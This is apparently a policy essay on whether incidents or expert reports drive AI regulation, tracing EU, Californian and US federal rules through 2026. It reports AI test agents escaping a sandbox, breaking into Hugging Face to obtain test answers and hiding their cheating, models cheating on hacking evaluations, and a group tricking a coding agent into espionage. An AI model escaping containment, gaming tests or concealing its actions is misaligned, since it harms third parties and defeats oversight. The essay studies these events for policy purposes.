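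These figures depend partly on the method. Five of Schiff's seven categories of event were traditional, so if mentions had been spread evenly across the categories, 71% would have been traditional. Concern among experts also counted as traditional. Schiff did all the coding himself, and he used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's, which requires sudden harm. Still, 96% is far above 71%, and by 2020 wrongful arrests, biased hiring software and fatal self-driving crashes had all been in the news.

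Schiff's result conflicts with *Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, which argues that high-profile incidents have played a key role in AI policy. It cites the opposition to a British algorithm for sorting visa applications, an American law on AI in job interviews and California's requirement that bots identify themselves. Both can be right, because these examples concern particular rules, while Schiff studied executive-branch strategy papers meant largely to promote AI. He did not examine Congress or the states, where most American responses to scandal took place.

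Schiff's findings also show that an event can draw officials' attention to AI without causing harm, as a rival country's investment plan or a machine's victory at a board game can. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 seems to have drawn attention to AI in Sweden's public debate too. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from before and after the release. Its preliminary findings suggest that academics were leading the discussion more than politicians were, and that the discussion had become more concerned with risk. The release may have given experts a larger audience.

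### Interests, courts and competition

Some explanations give events a much smaller role. One is that industries block rules that would cost them money. A report that recommends safety tests threatens a few companies, which will read it closely, and benefits millions of people who will never hear of it. An event shows some of those people that they have a stake. This explanation fits the theories of attention quite well, but it predicts weaker rules where the industry is strong, even after a terrible event. California, for example, chose the milder of two bills on companion chatbots.

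Another explanation is that governments regulate to compete. Ronit Justo-Hanani traced the EU's reform of AI policy from 2017 in the journal *Policy Sciences* (2022) and found that global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure and the preferences of actors within Europe all mattered at different stages. The EU wanted a single market for AI with rules that would make people trust it, and it already had procedures for regulating risky products. A scandal is not needed to explain why a law with those aims appeared, but scandals better explain individual clauses, such as the ban on scraping images of faces.

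Courts can also change policy without a sudden event. Baumgartner and Jones give the example of the 1998 American tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and ended its billboard advertising. It resulted mostly from the legal theories of Mississippi's attorney general, who sued to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers. Other states copied him. The medical evidence was decades old by then, but the dispute had moved to the courts.

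Tobacco also had a report that did move policy. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a review of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the next year Congress passed a law requiring warnings on cigarette packets. Officials released the review on a Saturday, partly to get it into the Sunday papers. The review had the government's authority, gave a simple answer and reached nearly everyone at once, which few technical reports do.

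### Is it irrational to react to an event?

Reacting to an event is often reasonable, because an event is evidence. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of hospital software that sets drug doses poses a serious risk. Then the software orders a dangerous dose. She believes the chance of such an event in a given year is 40% if the risk is serious and 10% if it is not.

Among 1,000 kinds of software like this one, the risk would be serious in 100, and 40 of those would have an event during the year. Of the other 900, 90 would have one. After an event, her estimate that the risk is serious should therefore rise from 10% to 40 in 130, or about 31%, which means the risk is still probably not serious.

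Suppose a rule would cost $20 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if the risk is serious. A legislator who thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is serious expects $10 million of benefit and should vote no. If an event raises her estimate to 31%, the expected benefit is $31 million and she should vote yes. A legislature of careful people could therefore do nothing for years and then act suddenly after one event.

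She can overestimate the risk by ignoring hospitals where nothing happened. The 31% estimate assumes that only one hospital uses the software. If ten do, and each has the same chance of an event, she should expect about four events in a year if the risk is serious and one if it is not. She has seen one, so her estimate should fall to about 1%. Even three quiet hospitals alongside the one in the news would nearly cancel out the evidence from the event and leave her at 12%. But a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety if hospitals often fail to notice or report dangerous doses.

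Vividness can also mislead the legislator. Suppose a patient's daughter films the software freezing during an emergency, and the film spreads widely. All hospital software freezes sometimes, so this might be only 1.25 times as likely if the risk is serious, which should raise her estimate that it is serious from 10% to 12%. If she treats the film like the dangerous dose, which was four times as likely if the risk is serious, she goes to 31%. A dull test report with a result 20 times as likely if the risk is serious should take her from 10% to 69%, but she may never open it. An availability cascade would mislead her through repetition. If she counts a second newspaper's story about the dangerous dose as a second event, she reaches 64% with no new information.

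*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests automated tools to flag incidents that get far more coverage than their severity deserves. Kuran and Sunstein propose stronger measures, including peer review, cost-benefit analysis and better protection of civil servants from public pressure. Sunstein's later article, *Precautions against What* (2005), adds that every precaution creates hazards of its own, and that people notice whichever hazard comes most easily to mind.

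None of this fully explains why a report and an event of equal weight have such different effects. Legislators may have some good reasons to respond more to the event, since they are busy and cannot easily check a report, and its authors may have something to gain, whereas a wrong dose is hard to invent. Kuran and Sunstein concede that it can be rational for people with little time and information to rely on whatever incidents come to mind.

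Events also show what people object to, which estimates of risk cannot settle. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue in *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein, that disputes over risk are partly disputes between ways of life, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. They want rational decision procedures that also take account of the public's values, and admit that these are hard to design. Ofqual knew how often its model agreed with exam grades before it released the results, but ministers learned only from the protests how strongly pupils objected to grades that depended on their school's past performance.

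## What shaped frontier AI rules before the summer of 2026?

In 2023, governments began writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No such model was known to have caused a disaster, so the rules were based mostly on forecasts. Two company announcements had more influence on the timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Both announcements drew officials' attention much as a scandal does, though neither was a scandal like the one over England's exam grades.

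### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser try a large language model, and the quickest official reaction used existing law. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service for about four weeks in spring 2023, mainly over its use of personal data, until OpenAI made changes.

Worry about future models led to broader rules. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The next month Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced a summit on AI safety, which was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology,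 though they could cite no AI catastrophe in either field.

The declaration was not binding. The summit's lasting result was a British government body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), that tests new models for dangerous abilities. Its measurements became some of the best technical evidence available before Mythos.

Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required developers to tell the government about their largest training projects and share the results of their safety tests. A *Mission: Impossible* film may have played a small part in the order. Biden's aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that the president had watched the film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found more to worry about. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

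### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their use, so software that ranks job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model that can do both jobs, and many others, is hard to classify this way.

EU member states were discussing rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared. They considered a French proposal on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. On 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, adopted a position that contained a new title on such systems (Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*). Twenty-seven governments do not draft and agree a new title in six days, so ChatGPT's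 release cannot be the reason the text covered general-purpose AI.

ChatGPT probably explains why the EU's duties on general-purpose AI became stricter. The Council's position had left a later implementing act to settle how the high-risk rules applied to general-purpose systems, as Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) describes. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) argues that ChatGPT then surprised European policymakers and led to significant changes. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct, but the Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed in the deal of December 2023, according to Agence Europe.

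### Why the EU counts computing operations

The final Act puts light duties on developers of all general-purpose models, such as documenting how they built them. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations (additions or multiplications), a measure of computing power, though its developer can argue otherwise.

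A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as 6 × the number of adjustable values in the model × the number of word fragments in its training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion values and was trained on about 300 billion fragments. That makes 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A model of the same size would need about 9.5 trillion fragments to reach the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest model on sale when the negotiators met, at about twice the threshold.

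The computing threshold rests on a forecast, not on a past accident: models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, and more capable models could do more damage. The negotiators chose computing because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford that much computing.

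A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated quickly. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, then after two years a model as capable as one that took 10^25 operations would need about 10^24 and fall below the threshold. The European Commission can therefore change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

### California's veto and its second attempt

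California publicly had the same argument over thresholds. In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

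OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but disputed the bill's analysis of risk. He objected that it judged models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that rules should rest on empirical evidence.

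He also asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that the science of testing AI is too immature for policymakers to insist on randomised trials, as medicine can, so they should also use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies. The report did not endorse any bill. It called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommended public disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

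Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

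SB 53 is the best example in this period of expert work shaping a binding rule without any event to prompt it, but that influence was limited. Wiener had introduced the bill in January 2025, and whistleblower protection was already in SB 1047. The expert report most plausibly explains the duties on disclosure and incident reporting, which he added in July, a few weeks after it came out. The law also kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, despite Newsom's complaint about judging models by size. Lobbying probably explains why it dropped SB 1047's mandatory audits and shutdown requirement, which companies had disliked most.

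New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois legislators were considering a similar bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act, when Bommasani and colleagues wrote. These state rules may not last, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

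### What Anthropic disclosed in April 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

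Anthropic limited access to Mythos to large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It gave them up to $100 million in free use so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic had not trained Mythos to hack. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. This supports a threshold based on general computing power, since a rule aimed only at purpose-built hacking tools would not have covered Mythos.

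Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Some experts suspected a marketing ploy. But David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI and a frequent critic of Anthropic, told people to take the model seriously, according to PBS's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*.

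### The warnings before Mythos

Specialists already knew about the danger. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, which implies that the length grows almost sixfold in a year rather than 2.8-fold.

On 30 March 2026, eight days before Anthropic's announcement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on tests in which AI models attacked a simulated company network. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the best public models had gone in eighteen months from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. No government responded with a rule on releasing models.

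In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into helping with espionage against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic did not name the victims, and the attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. Neither this harmful incident nor the measured trend led Washington to write a rule about testing models, but the Mythos announcement did within two months.

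### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI rules. By 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, was talking about releasing models only once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The White House drafted a much milder plan for voluntary review before release and invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May.

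It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned the president that morning to warn that a voluntary system could become a licensing regime. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged him a few days earlier to make testing mandatory.

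Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June without a ceremony. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention Mythos. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, down from 90 in the leaked draft. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability rather than a count of training operations. The order also sets up a clearing house, led by the Treasury, to coordinate efforts to find and fix software flaws. One clause states that nothing in the section on model review authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

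### Was Mythos the cause?

The order came eight weeks after the announcement and deals almost entirely with hacking, which is consistent with the announcement having influenced it. The Treasury's unusual lead role also matches Bessent's early alarm about the banks.

Mythos explains less about how the policy was prepared, because parts of it already existed. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites one source as saying that a related plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests was in the works before Mythos. The Commerce Department already had voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order. In Kingdon's terms, the solution was already in circulation, and Mythos gave officials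 who had rejected it a reason to revive parts of it.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, lists other influences, including evidence that advanced models had evaded the limits people set on them and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. During contract talks in February, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which largely shut it out of federal contracts.

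The quarrel explains the national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June much better than it explains Executive Order 14409. The memorandum tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no supplier can switch off or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on, which is a direct response to a contractor that set conditions. The executive order has no such clause, and it contains nothing about models that evade their operators either. If anything, the quarrel hindered the response to Mythos, since officials had to look for ways around their own ban before agencies could use the model.

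### Technical evidence or a vivid demonstration?

There was good technical evidence of Mythos's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill and placed the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out soon afterwards, was two to three months ahead of it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found that Mythos was a step up, at a time when AI cyber capabilities were already improving rapidly.

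Officials were alarmed by AI's ability to find software flaws, which also made the headlines, but the clear advance was in writing code that exploits them, which Epoch AI treats as a separate skill. The advance in finding flaws is uncertain. Severe flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was paying for much extra searching at the time. In curl, which is heavily checked networking software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

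On the old trend, a model this good at exploitation would have arrived around November 2026 anyway, so a government that acted on measurements could have begun preparing in 2025. The April announcement added examples that a banker could understand and a company's refusal to sell its best product. That refusal made the warning more credible than a test score because it cost the company sales. Mythos therefore influenced Washington as a harmful incident would, although nobody had been hurt, and the technical findings mostly determined the order's subject.

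Concern about Mythos brought the issue to the president but was not enough to produce a strong rule. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, traces the order to Mythos but concludes that the concern did very little to change the administration's approach. A few phone calls from people with access to the president then cut the review period by two-thirds.

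### The export controls of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after promising not to create a licensing requirement, the government imposed one on a single company, Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it an "is-informed" letter, which tells one firm that a particular export needs a licence. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two new versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

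The letter covered every foreign national, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials had reportedly learned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter gave misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia as the reason. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risk.

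The strictest American action on frontier AI up to that point followed a private technical finding rather than public outrage. It came within three days of the models' release, before the public had heard about any problem. The administration had a legal tool ready and was already nervous about Mythos, and it seems to have acted before weighing the finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that government researchers who later tested both the original and the improved safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

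The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from 1 July. Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and promised officials earlier access to future models, quick warnings about weaknesses and staff to help with testing. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners before releasing them publicly on 9 July (Coleman, 2026, in *Coleman's AI Policy Update*), so in practice the voluntary review began before its rules existed.

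Officials presented those rules to the leading companies in early August, after OpenAI's models had broken into the company Hugging Face. The officials decided not to publish the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan's sources said the rules appear to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Less than two weeks earlier, American and British government testers had reported that one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts.

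## What did the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models change?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while American officials were still working out the review of new models that Executive Order 14409 had called for. By early December the breach had led to letters, a Senate hearing, several bills and promises that six companies signed at the White House, but to no binding rule. It seems to have had more effect on what American politicians were willing to propose. In June a leading Democrat and a leading Republican in the House of Representatives wanted to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but in December all three main bills on frontier AI left stricter state laws in place.

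### What happened

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released to the public less than two weeks earlier, and another was a more capable prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and kept the models in a closed environment. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

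Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and ended it on 13 July, two days after it began. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's policy memo, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. The agents had gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). The breach injured nobody, and the financial damage seems to have been small.

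OpenAI missed an earlier chance to stop the test. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports, based on the company's own review, that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. On-call staff let the test continue. Chris Painter, who heads METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face, and that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

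Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. By September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta disclosed a testing incident in August (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies, according to The Indian Express.

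Technical evidence of this kind of behaviour existed before the breach. METR had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat on its hacking tests, in 8% to 14% of attempts, often by attacking a system other than the intended target. The *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

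### What followed, and how much of it is binding

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, not passed |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act, first version | Bill, not passed |
| 31 July and 10 September | Letters to OpenAI from members of Congress | Requests for information |
| 4 August | Review of the most capable models before release | Voluntary, under unpublished rules |
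| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary promise |
| 29 September | Lawsuit against OpenAI in California | Claim under an existing law |
| 30 September | Senate hearing | None |
| 1 October | Hawley and Murphy's liability bill | Bill, not passed |
| 30 November | Britain's call for an international agreement | Proposal |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the White House accord | Voluntary promise |
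| Early December | SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | A discussion draft and two bills, not passed |

OpenAI made the quickest changes. It deactivated the prototype, blocked its own researchers from using it and tightened its test environments, which it said would slow its research.

### The reporting laws that probably did not apply

California, New York and Illinois already required large developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term the three states define identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that the definition covered the breach.

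Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe as California's SB 53 defines it. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the breach arguably meets the condition about tests. In July nobody outside the company knew whether the models had hidden anything, but Painter's testimony has since made deception much easier to argue. The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought that an incident with no injuries and limited financial loss fell far short of the mass harm the laws describe. Even if the laws applied, they would have required OpenAI to report little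 more than a date and a short summary.

Covino and colleagues also think the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds, which legislators had set with experts' forecasts of catastrophe in mind. The experts were right to single out hacking, but the first confirmed break-in of this kind was much smaller than the catastrophes they forecast.

### The Kill Switch bill was older than the news

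On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) in the House. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut down a system, and could fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company could ask for the order to be reconsidered but would have to comply in the meantime.

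According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors gave two reasons for the bill, the Hugging Face breach and the government's use of export controls in June to take two of Anthropic's models offline. The bill's history suggests that the export controls were the cause, because the printed text is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything publicly. Lieu has also written that in June Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument", which the bill would replace with a defined procedure.

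The bill fits the breach less well. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses), and OpenAI's models escaped during a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the models left their controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in such an environment. But an emergency order would have come too late anyway. Hugging Face had ended the attack eight days before OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility, so for most of that time officials would not have known whose models to shut down.

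On 6 August Lieu argued that further hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year. In September John Kennedy, a Republican senator, was preparing his own kill switch bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senate leaders had no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the House over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

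### Letters, a hearing and a liability bill

On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they raised the escape and OpenAI's apparent failure to detect it as it happened.

The Senate moved more slowly. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September, more than seven weeks after the disclosure. The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. The senators' letters were about the breach, but ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that a resignation may explain their timing. Two days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced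 he was resigning and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety.

Hawley chaired a hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators this would be hard because criminal laws usually require proof that a person intended the act, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one. He suggested strict liability, which makes a company responsible even if it was not at fault, for cases in which AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, none of which happened in the Hugging Face breach.

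Senators disagreed about whether China would restrain its AI. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government which restricts its internet so heavily would let AI agents run unchecked. Ernst's objection is strongest against a pause like the one in the bill Bernie Sanders announced in September, which would halt advanced AI development until a regulator wrote safety rules. It is much weaker against liability for break-ins, which would mainly slow companies that test carelessly.

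By the next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill passes the checks on timing and content more easily than the Kill Switch Act because it came after the breach and deals with the harm to Hugging Face.

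A court might act before Congress does. On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law on access to computers. It wants an injunction to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". As with Clearview AI, a private group is relying on a law that predates the scandal.

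### The review rules and the White House accord

The review framework that officials discussed with companies on 4 August was already in preparation before the breach. The executive order of 2 June had set the 30-day period for voluntary review, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes. The framework looked like a response to the breach because the discussion came two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) also reported it as following a series of incidents in which models had gone rogue.

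The framework also fits the breach poorly, because companies submit models before release and OpenAI never planned to release its prototype. Covino and colleagues recommend extending the order to models that companies use only internally.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more likely to have resulted from the breach. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed it on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The clause that most suggests a link is a request that companies make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this wording to the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

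Some of the accord's other terms are more relevant to the breach than others. The accord calls for each company to have an internal team that checks whether monitoring works and whether staff fix the problems it finds. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. The accord also calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, which might have exposed weaknesses in the test environment beforehand. Finally, it calls for an independent board committee to oversee the whole system, though OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee when the breach happened.

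None of these measures requires a company to tell the victim, the government or the public about a break-in, or to pay for the damage. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI came forward.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump described it as morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu).

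The administration's AI task force met the six companies in early December and agreed on the first dates with them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

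The accord passes the checks on timing and content, since the companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and it includes a clause on hacking. The comparison with similar cases is less clear. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people directed the AI attacks, and Washington didn't ask companies for anything like the accord. The response may have differed in 2026 because OpenAI's models acted without instructions to attack anyone. It may equally have differed because four companies had reported break-ins by September 2026, in which case the breach alone might not have been enough to bring about the accord.

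### Three bills in December

On 4 June Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models (Reuters' *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* (2026)). Seven weeks later, on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, they and several colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from large developers. The bill was still meant to replace differing state rules with a national standard.

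By 4 December Trahan had revised the bill, and two others had joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release |
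| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with the breach. Evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally, which could have covered OpenAI's prototype. The company would also be liable for unintended actions its models took against outsiders such as Hugging Face. However, most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after it became law. One of its three sponsors is a Republican, and neither of the other two bills has a formal Republican sponsor.

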